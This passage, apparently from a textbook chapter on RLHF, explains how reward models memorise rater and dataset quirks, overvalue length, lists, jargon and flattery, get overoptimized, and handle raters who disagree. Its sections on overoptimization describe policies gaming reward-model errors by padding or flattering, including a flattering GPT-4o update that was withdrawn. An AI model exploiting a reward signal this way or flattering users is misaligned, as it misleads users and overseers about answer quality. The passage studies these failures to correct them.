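CleanRM can represent such errors because its two flip rates can differ and can depend on the answer, but it has to learn about the errors from the clean labels. An expert who knows that hot water shrinks wool can provide labels that reveal them. If the "clean" labels come from asking ordinary raters several times and taking the majority, they will have the same bias toward longer answers, and CleanRM will calibrate the rest of the data to match that bias.

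## What reward models memorise about raters and datasets

A reward model usually trains without any record of which rater made which choice, but it can still learn one rater's taste from clues in the text. In many datasets raters write their own prompts, so each rater's favourite topics and phrases recur in the pairs they judge. A rater who supplies a large share of the labels also shifts the average preference the model learns toward their own, even if nothing in the text identifies them.

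Suppose one rater picks answers with bulleted steps 90% of the time, and the other raters are indifferent to bullets. If this rater supplies 1% of the labels, bulleted answers win 50.4% of comparisons, and the reward model scores them 0.02 above equally good plain ones. If the rater supplies 24% of the labels, bulleted answers win 59.6% and the gap is 0.39. If the rater supplies 80% of the labels on knitting questions, bulleted answers win 82% of those comparisons and the gap for knitting is 1.5. The reward model has then learned one rater's preference as a general rule about knitting questions.

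### Testing on people outside the training data

The 24% comes from OpenBookQA, a real dataset, though one of exam-style science questions rather than comparisons. One of its 84 writers wrote that share of the questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied it along with two other datasets written by crowdworkers.

The researchers trained BERT, a leading language model at the time, with and without a code identifying the writer of each example. The code raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The improvement on CommonsenseQA, the third dataset, was small enough to be chance. BERT could also often identify the writer from the text alone. Its F1 scores for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers were between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 means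 no missed or false identifications.

Geva and colleagues then held out all the examples by particular people. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on five groups of less productive writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy dropped for about half the groups. To test whether some people simply write harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a productive writer's examples into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that writer's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that BERT had lacked exposure to the writer's style. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples spread more evenly among 380 people.

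Writing a question reveals more about a person than clicking on an answer, so these results may exaggerate the problem for reward models. The InstructGPT paper tested this directly in 2022 by dividing its raters into five groups, training reward models on four and testing them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the held-out raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training data. The training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate set of raters who had contributed no training data also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's.

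A loss of 2.8 points suggests that these reward models had learned little that was specific to individual raters. But the raters were a team of about 40 contractors who had passed the same screening test, followed the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room. The separate set of raters skipped the screening but came from the same suppliers. A held-out-rater test can't detect habits that the held-out raters share with the others.

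### Measuring memorisation pair by pair

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which choices a reward model has memorised. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, estimated this for every pair in two datasets, using a measure called counterfactual memorisation:

$$\text{memorisation} = \text{average } P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \text{ if trained on the pair} - \text{the same average if not}$$

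Suppose reward models give the chosen answer in a pair a probability of 95% if they trained on that pair and 40% if they didn't. Memorisation is the difference, 0.55, and the models have stored a choice that they could not have predicted. If the probabilities are 95% and 93%, a general rule was enough to predict the choice.

The researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset, with every pair missing from five subsets. They left out whole raters at a time, so whenever a pair was missing, all of that rater's other pairs were missing too. Each memorisation estimate is therefore a small test on a held-out rater, but a high estimate could mean either that the reward model stored the particular choice or that it learned the rater's taste from their other choices. Verhoeven and colleagues think storing particular choices matters more, because memorisation varied much more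 among one rater's pairs than between raters.

One dataset was PRISM, with about 1,400 raters and 57,900 pairs, in which the first answers in each conversation came from 21 language models. The other was the English part of Community Alignment, with about 770 raters in India and the United States and 137,000 pairs, in which one language model wrote every answer. The reward models were small, with a billion parameters. To make memorisation easier to study, the researchers trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one, so a reward model with ordinary training would probably memorise less. A smaller set of runs with a model three times the size gave very similar results, with slightly more memorisation.

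To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, the researchers described every pair by features such as answer length, tone, refusals and the rater's background. They trained another small network to predict the reward models' performance from these features and calculated how much each group of features changed the prediction. Larger numbers in the table mean a stronger influence.

| Features | PRISM, trained on | PRISM, held out | Community, trained on | Community, held out |
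|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which language model answered | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The stronger the preference, the better the reward models did on training pairs, but preference strength made much less difference on held-out pairs. The models widened the score gap on easy pairs, where the preference was strong, rather than judging them by general rules and memorising only the difficult ones, as they ideally would. Widening the gap on easy pairs is a safe way to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss because few other labels contradict it. In PRISM this result is partly built in, because the training loss included the strength of each preference. The pattern was the same in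 Community Alignment, where the loss did not include preference strength and the researchers estimated it from how different raters had judged the same prompt.

In PRISM, the strongest influence on memorisation was which language model had written the answers. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, but language models have recognisable styles, and the reward models consistently scored some language models above others. Their ranking of the 21 language models was close to the raters' (rank correlation above 0.8). When a rater preferred an answer from a usually unpopular language model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it.

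Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as an artefact of how PRISM was built. That seems partly right, but some language models do give better answers, so preferring their answers partly reflects quality. This preference becomes an error when a policy copies a popular model's style without its substance, or when a new model writes good answers in an unfamiliar style.

In the Community Alignment dataset, the reward models did much worse on held-out raters who had at most finished secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these raters and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. The main difference was that nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through the raters' prompts and preferences.

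The effect of recruitment cannot be separated from that of schooling, because almost everyone in the second wave had at most a secondary education. Each training subset left out only about a fifth of the raters, so it still included most of the second wave. If these raters had shared a taste and the reward models had learned it, the models should have predicted the held-out members' labels more accurately. The low accuracy on those members fits better with noisier labels, or with tastes that differed from person to person. A reward model can fit such labels only by memorising them, as with random label flips.

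Length and complexity influenced the reward models more on held-out pairs than on pairs they had trained on. This suggests that the models favoured longer answers by default and memorised the exceptions. Consistent with this, the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs tended to have very short chosen answers, sometimes a single word. The models also favoured answers that complied with a request, and had to memorise the cases where raters preferred a refusal. By contrast, when a rater preferred a flattering answer that accepted the rater's framing without question, the models predicted the choice poorly unless they had trained on it.

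The evidence that reward models memorise individual raters is weak. PRISM includes 77 pieces of information about each rater, but together they only modestly predicted memorisation, with an influence of 0.06 compared with 0.45 for the model that wrote the answer. This analysis could miss purely personal tastes, since a rater's demographics and stated values may not predict whether they like bullet points. The study gives much stronger evidence that reward models memorise how a dataset was put together. All its results are associations, and the estimates for individual pairs are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs.

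### When the reward model has a bias that its raters lack

A reward model can learn to favour longer answers even if its raters don't like length for its own sake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers isolated each feature by having GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, and ideally differed only in that feature. The researchers made 100 such pairs for each feature, collected three human judgments on each pair, and compared the majority preference with those of four open reward models.

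On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for lists, which people also liked. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of the length pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

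So people mildly disliked these features when they came without extra substance, but the reward models scored them higher. A plausible explanation is that the features usually occur together with something useful. A longer answer often contains more information, so raters choose it for the information and the reward model learns to favour length. When GPT-4o adds only words, the reward model still gives the longer answer a higher score, even though raters no longer have a reason to prefer it.

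Even a small imbalance in the labels may be enough to start a bias in a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data shared by all four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The 39.4% probably overstates the reward models' errors, because the human raters often disagreed with each other. The published agreement rates imply that, among pairs with a clear majority, all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the flattery pairs. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time, although these raters could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. A reward model that contradicts such a majority isn't clearly wrong. The result for vagueness is more reliable, with about 57% unanimous, but the three raters for those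 pairs were members of the research team.

Some quirks don't come from the preference data. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token (a word or a fragment of one) as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The ten include all four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Two of those four have the same developer and trained on the same preference data, but one started from Google's Gemma 2 and the other from Meta's Llama 3.2. The first ranked "love" highest and the second "freedom". Raters can't explain the difference, since the labels were the same, so it probably comes from the starting language model. Across all ten, however, sharing a starting model explained only a little of the similarity between rankings after Christian and colleagues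 controlled for the reward models' positions on a standard benchmark.

### Repairing known biases with edited answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases with additional training data. They selected training pairs in which neither answer had the feature in question, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model further on the edited pairs. Since the feature appeared only in rejected answers, the reward model learned to stop rewarding it. Between 500 and 1,000 edited pairs per feature were enough.

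This reduced average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It also fell by 3 points for length and rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, but these three changes could be chance. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

The increases make sense because the method trains reward models to treat a feature as always bad. People often like lists, and the reward models' preference for them had been no stronger than people's. Someone therefore needs to identify the bias before using the method and check that raters don't want the feature.

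### How policy training magnifies errors

The toy model by Gao and colleagues, in which half of any gain in score is real, also applies to best-of-n sampling. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and their true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is true quality plus an independent error with the same standard deviation, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the best of the 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations, or 2.50 points, above the mean.

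The chosen answer is therefore 1.25 points better than average, and the other 1.25 points are error. Selecting on true quality would gain 1.77 points, so this is still a useful improvement.

In this example the error is random for each answer, so no general habit reliably produces a high error. A policy trained on many prompts would find the error hard to exploit, and much of it would cancel out across prompts. A stable taste is easier to exploit. Suppose the error is instead a 2-point bonus for bullets, and half of the starting model's answers have bullets. This error also has a standard deviation of 1, but the policy can get the bonus on every prompt by always using bullets, which raises its average score by 1 point without making any answer better.

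The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Going from bullets in half the answers to bullets in all of them produces a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. Best-of-16 selection produces a divergence of log 16 − 15/16, or 1.84, by the usual formula, which Aouad and colleagues also use. If the starting model already has a habit half the time, adopting it everywhere can therefore raise the score with only a small KL penalty.

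A policy can also exaggerate a habit beyond anything in the answers the raters saw. Suppose adding L paragraphs to an answer improves it by L − L²/4 points. The improvement peaks at 1 point with two extra paragraphs and falls to zero with four. If the reward model adds a bonus of 1 point per extra paragraph, its score is 2L − L²/4, which rises from 3 with two extra paragraphs to a peak of 4 with four. A policy that maximises this score therefore adds four paragraphs, which make the answer no better than adding none. A bonus for flattery can have the same effect, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

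### Evidence of overoptimization

Researchers can't ask people to judge every answer during training, so most experiments use a large reward model as a stand-in. The large model labels comparisons, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the researchers optimise against the smaller model while tracking the score the large model gives. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that this score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and eventually fell.

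Aouad and colleagues measured how much it helps to train reward models on more comparisons, using between 600 and 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter stand-in labelled the comparisons, and the trained reward models were used for best-of-n selection with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest true gain grew approximately with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The 500-fold increase in data raises that square root by only about 40%. The pattern still held, slightly less closely, when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

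Their theory suggests letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would then allow only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a much sharper decline when they trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were judges that compare two stories and output a verdict, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The stand-in was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with 79% of the votes on new pairs of stories. The researchers trained the policies on the smaller judges' verdicts, using a version of DPO that keeps generating new pairs from the current policy.

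With one trained reasoning judge, the policy's rating from the stand-in peaked at 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. On the usual Elo scale, the stand-in would prefer the policy's best version to its final version about 85% of the time. With an untrained judge of the same size, the policy's rating was 542 at the same stage. The trained judge therefore produced a lower-rated final policy, although it was much better at predicting the stand-in's choices between human-written stories (83.2% against 60.0%).

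The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs, but the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. High accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee that a judge will train a good policy, because training produces new kinds of stories and the result depends on where the judge goes wrong on those. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful. A limited check with a different stand-in was inconclusive.

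In a test that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on that model stopped carrying over to the other.

All these experiments miss errors that the raters share. The stand-in supplies both the training labels and the measure of true quality, so if it favours length, padded answers will score as an improvement. In the test by Bai and colleagues, both halves of the data came from the same pool of raters, so both reward models would learn any bias those raters shared. People without such a bias could find the policy getting worse well before its measured quality starts to fall.

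## One reward model for raters who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, but raters can have stable, opposite tastes. If half of them like bulleted steps and the other half dislike them, no score for bullets suits both groups, and collecting more labels won't change that. The Bradley–Terry model treats this disagreement as momentary noise around a shared preference, so its scores may match nobody's preferences.

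### Lukewarm coffee

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with two simulated raters who compare cups of coffee. One loves iced coffee and supplies 40% of the comparisons, and the other loves hot coffee and supplies 60%. The dataset contains the two temperatures and the choice, but not which rater made it. A model trained on these comparisons learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater enjoys.

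When one cup of coffee is iced and the other hot, the raters have strong but opposite preferences, so each cup wins about half the time. A single set of scores can reproduce this only by rating both cups about the same, as though one rater hardly cared about temperature. One rater who likes both iced and hot coffee, but not lukewarm, produces quite different comparisons, and a model trained on those learned to score both iced and hot coffee above lukewarm.

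The same thing happened with a small language model and two simulated raters, one favouring short sentences and the other long ones. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than a model of either rater's taste would. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two tastes in the coffee example without knowing who made each choice, but the same approach failed on the language model.

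### Ranking by win rate

Lukewarm coffee might be a fair compromise if both raters found it drinkable. We would need to know how much each rater dislikes it, and pooled comparisons lose most of that information.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 2 points and the other 40% prefer B by 4. A's average utility, the mean of the raters' own scores, is then 0.4 points below B's (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4). But a rater who prefers A by 2 picks it 88.1% of the time, and one who prefers B by 4 picks A 1.8% of the time. A therefore wins 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8% = 53.6% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward model scores it 0.14 points above B.

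The ranking reverses because the S-shaped curve flattens out. A rater who prefers one option by 4 points already chooses it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference adds hardly any votes. If the minority preferred B by 40 points, A would still win 52.8% of the comparisons.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of winning against the alternatives, given unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

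An equation by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, makes it easy to see why. Training usually includes a small penalty, of strength λ, on large scores. At the best fit, every answer satisfies

$$\text{observed average win rate} = \text{predicted average win rate} + \lambda \times \text{score}$$

Both terms on the right are larger for the higher-scoring answer, so it must also have the higher observed win rate.

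Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, the information may determine whether they can afford to study. Mentioning the grant gives higher average utility, but training on the pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

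The same paper proves that even when raters disagree, pooling ranks answers by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for every answer. So pooling mainly risks misranking answers that differ in features a minority cares about far more than the majority does.

An answer's win rate also depends on which other answers are in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case with two equally common types of rater and three answers. Increasing the third answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first. The paper also estimates scores for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. A different mix of alternatives could change the ranking in 306 of them (20%) and the top option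 in 136.

In another example from the paper, one type of rater loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest win rate. However, they win only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so a policy trained with a KL penalty would hardly favour them.

Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility is also hard to measure, because a careless rater's strong preference looks like a weak one.

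### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

A wins 53.6% of comparisons in the 60/40 population, and it would win the same share if everybody preferred A by 0.14. Average utility favours B in the divided population and A in the uniform one. Because the win rates are the same, we can't determine which answer to rank first from anonymous data on this pair, however much we collect.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data. Procaccia and colleagues showed that the error in the scores can be arbitrarily large with only two raters and two answers, even if both raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Shirali and colleagues extended the impossibility to every model in which the chance of a choice varies continuously with the score gap. Getting around this impossibility requires either some record of who made which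 choice or another signal, such as the response times used by Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

Knowing that two labels came from the same person helps distinguish stable disagreement from momentary noise. If a rater from the divided population judges A and B twice, the chance of picking A both times is 0.6 × 0.881² + 0.4 × 0.018² = 46.6%. In the uniform population it is 0.536² = 28.7%. Stable disagreement between raters makes each rater's choices match more often than the overall win rate predicts, whereas momentary noise does not.

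Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. They train a model to predict two choices by the same rater, usually on different prompts, and use it to estimate how much the score gap varies between raters. They then add this estimate to the DPO loss as an extra term. Raters don't have to judge anything twice, and the only information needed about them is which labels came from the same rater. The correction is only approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the policy from an unpopular middle option toward the options with the highest average utility.

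An exact correction needs much more. Suppose five raters judge every pair, and three prefer A by 2 units of utility while two prefer B by 4. All five will agree only about once in 540 times, but 88% of those unanimous verdicts will favour B. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 88% corresponds to a gap of 2, and dividing by the five raters gives 0.4, which is B's lead in average utility. This works because the probability of a unanimous verdict is the product of the individual probabilities, so the raters' utility gaps add up.

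Shirali and colleagues prove that a loss built this way finds the right policy if every type of rater labels every pair. They also prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and is guaranteed to find the right policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree, which in this example is 99.8% of the data. A developer who wants to use all the data has to fit a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

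Training on unanimous labels may bring only a modest practical gain. In a test with three simulated types of rater, who liked long, short and medium-length texts, an ordinary reward model agreed with the raters' average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%.

### How often raters disagree

Real datasets contain many contested pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that had previously been available only as combined verdicts. Four raters judged each pair in MultiPref, and three to five did in HelpSteer2. The paper counts a pair as contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By that definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

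These percentages alone don't prove that raters' tastes differ. The small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested that about one choice in five goes against the rater's own preference. At that rate, four raters with identical preferences would disagree on 59% of pairs, although fewer pairs would count as disagreements if slight preferences were ignored.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of answer pairs that raters disagreed on and listed the likely causes, often several per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, prompts with more than one sensible reading in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts and had no repeated judgments to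 check whether each rater would make the same choice again.

Ordinary reward models left almost as large a gap between two answers' scores when raters disagreed as when they agreed. For one model, trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.22 when they didn't. The gap was 1.34 on pairs where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie.

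A Bradley–Terry reward model can represent an even split by giving both answers the same score. But equal scores could mean that every rater is indifferent or that half strongly prefer one answer and half the other, and a developer might want to treat those cases very differently.

A smaller study by Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), *Beyond the Binary*, supports the same conclusion. The correlation between a reward model's predictions and the estimated share of people who would prefer each answer was 0.80 for prompts with one right answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The test had only 150 pairs, and the estimated shares came from three raters guessing how ten others would vote.

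### Scores with a spread

One remedy is to have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In the simplest version, the model gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

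where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A large spread pulls the prediction toward 50% without forcing the means together.

The researchers tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward models had no information about which standard applied. In the simple version, the text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone and only 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected that the labels followed conflicting standards.

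A developer can then score answers cautiously, for example by using the 1st percentile of the range instead of the mean. An answer with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 then scores about −1.7, below one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores about 0.8. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred a harmful reply to a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Cautious scores from the best distributional model reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

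Caution makes sense when one group of raters is worried about harm. It works poorly for matters of taste, because it penalises any answer that some people dislike. In the coffee example, it would favour lukewarm coffee if both raters found it tolerable.

This version needs only one label per pair and no names, but it is still subject to the limit on anonymous data. It has to infer the spread from an assumed formula, and careless judgments can widen the spread just as differences in taste can. Zhang and colleagues gave their models more information by training on all the labels raters gave each pair, including ties and slight preferences. The table shows how often each model predicted raters' choices and how well it detected strongly contested pairs. For detection, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

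| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, loss of Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
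| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The new loss kept the accuracy of ordinary training and added some ability to spot disagreement. A detection score of 0.65 is still weak, enough to pick out the most divisive prompts for a person to check but not to decide automatically which labels reflect taste.

For datasets with only one label per pair, Padmakumar and colleagues collected ten judgments for each pair from a language model and required a larger gap between the reward model's scores when those judgments agreed. The correlation on prompts with several right answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63. However, this method fills in missing information about people with a language model's guesses.

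### A reward model for each rater

If the dataset records who made each choice, a developer can fit every rater separately. A full reward model per person would need far too many labels, so most methods share nearly everything. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, score an answer y to a prompt x for rater i as

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All raters share the functions φ, and only the K weights differ between them. During training, the method repeatedly fits the weights to a few of a rater's labels, tests them on that rater's other labels, and updates the starting weights so that the next fit is better. It also gives more influence to raters whose choices it predicts badly. This protects people with unusual tastes, but it could also favour careless raters, who are hard to predict too.

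Another approach assumes there are only a few types of rater, guesses each person's type, and fits a model for each type. Shirali and colleagues note that one such method, EM-DPO, has no guarantees and needs extra assumptions to identify the types.

The number of labels these methods use varies widely. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an accuracy of 59.8% with one comparison per person, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four, and settles on three. *PerSPL* (2026) uses 25 labelled comparisons for each rater in the Chatbot Arena training data and 12 for each new rater. On a set of Reddit summaries, it uses 100 or 150 per training rater.

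Three comparisons seem very few. Suppose a rater doesn't care about bullets and chooses at random between a bulleted and a plain answer. After five comparisons, there is a 37.5% chance that the rater has chosen the same style at least four times, which looks like a strong preference. After 25 comparisons, the chance of such a lopsided result (at least 20 choices of one style) is 0.4%. When a model can use many features, it is even more likely that one of them will match the rater's choices by coincidence.

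In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each rater's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, then set all the deviations to zero to test whether they help predict choices. On 200 raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, accuracy on new pairs changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same for the 37 raters with at least 250 comparisons. In PRISM, a rater's own fitted weights predicted that rater's choices no better than another rater's weights did.

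The shared part raised accuracy on Community Alignment from 64% for the original reward model to 67%, with a similar gain for 60 raters held out of training. Adjusting the weights for each of these 60 raters, using 5 to 50 of their labels, never improved accuracy over the shared weights, and using 5 labels lowered it by 1.2 points.

LoRe, an earlier method for personal reward models, overfitted badly in the same tests. It correctly predicted 99.5% of its training labels but only 61% of new ones, which is lower than without personalisation. LoRe's developers had published higher figures, but they told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in the data preparation had affected those figures.

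The researchers also checked that their method could find personal tastes. With simulated raters who had strong and conflicting preferences, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single set of shared weights predicted 52%. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so there were enough labels to detect a taste that strong. The method could still have missed weaker tastes. The personal weights were also limited to features extracted by an existing reward model, which was trained to predict general preferences.

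*P-GenRM* tests a different kind of model, and its figures for one to four comparisons come from Chatbot Arena, which Eldagla and colleagues didn't use, so these results don't refute it. But a personal reward model should have to beat both a well-fitted shared model and a model fitted to somebody else, and accuracy that rises with the number of labels doesn't show that it beats either one.

### Taste or error

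Personalisation is most justified when people want different things and their disagreement isn't about facts. Someone who wants short answers gains nothing from a compromise with someone who wants long ones. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested a method that uses a few comparisons from each user to choose answers or images for them from a fixed pool. The method's advantage with simulated users held with real users, in 120 sessions per setting.

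A personal reward model can learn a rater's mistakes along with their tastes, because both can be stable. Someone who believes hot water is good for wool will keep choosing the answer that recommends it, and their personal model will learn to favor that advice. A shared model could at least benefit from other raters who know better. The same goes for a person who responds well to flattery. With only a few labels, momentary noise also affects the personal weights and looks like a real preference.

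Testing a rater's personal reward model on new comparisons from the same rater can show that it has fitted momentary noise, but not that it has learned a consistent mistake. The rater will make the mistake again, and the model will score well for predicting it. Detecting the mistake requires evidence beyond the rater's choices, such as an expert's label or a bad result from following the advice the rater preferred.

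Developers can limit the damage by personalising length, format and tone while keeping one standard for factual accuracy and safety. Shirali and colleagues also accept that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Style and safety are hard to separate, though, because a rater who prefers a short answer may also be choosing one that omits a warning.

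## Response time as a measure of preference strength

People tend to choose quickly between an option they like and one they dislike, and slowly between two options they like about equally. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) notes that psychologists have documented this pattern in many experiments. The time a rater takes to choose may therefore indicate how strong the preference is, which a single choice can't, and it takes almost no effort to record.

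Several groups have developed ways to use response times in a reward model. Their methods work well with simulated raters and with quick decisions about money, but in a test with real raters and language-model answers, response times were no more useful than random numbers.

### The drift-diffusion model

Most of these methods use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person builds up noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary and determines their choice. Suppose a rater is comparing answers A and B. The evidence starts at zero, rises when something favours A and falls when something favours B. Its average rate of change is the drift, v, which represents how much better A seems to this rater. Random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time is added to the drift. The rater picks A if the evidence reaches +b and B if it reaches −b, and the response time is how long that takes.

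The boundary b measures caution, because a rater with a higher boundary waits for more evidence. (In the wine example, b stood for shared bias. Here it always means the boundary.) The model gives simple formulas for the choice and for the average time:

$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve like σ, but it runs from −1 to 1. A rater with no preference takes b² on average to decide.

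With b = 0.5, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of v. So the drift-diffusion model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when we ignore time. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of b and v, so we can't tell a careful rater with a weak preference from a hasty rater with a strong one by their choices alone.

Now count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The rater's average choice is then tanh(bv), and dividing it by the mean time gives

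$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}} = \frac{v}{b}$$

The table shows this for one rater with b = 0.5, with time in minutes.

| Drift v | Chooses A | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (weak) | 62.2% | 0.245 | 0.245 (14.7 s) | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.762 | 0.190 (11.4 s) | 4 |
| 4 (strong) | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.120 (7.2 s) | 8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.062 (3.7 s) | 16 |

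Choices and times together determine v and b. In the second row, a mean choice of 0.762 gives bv = 1 and the ratio gives v/b = 4, so v = 2 and b = 0.5.

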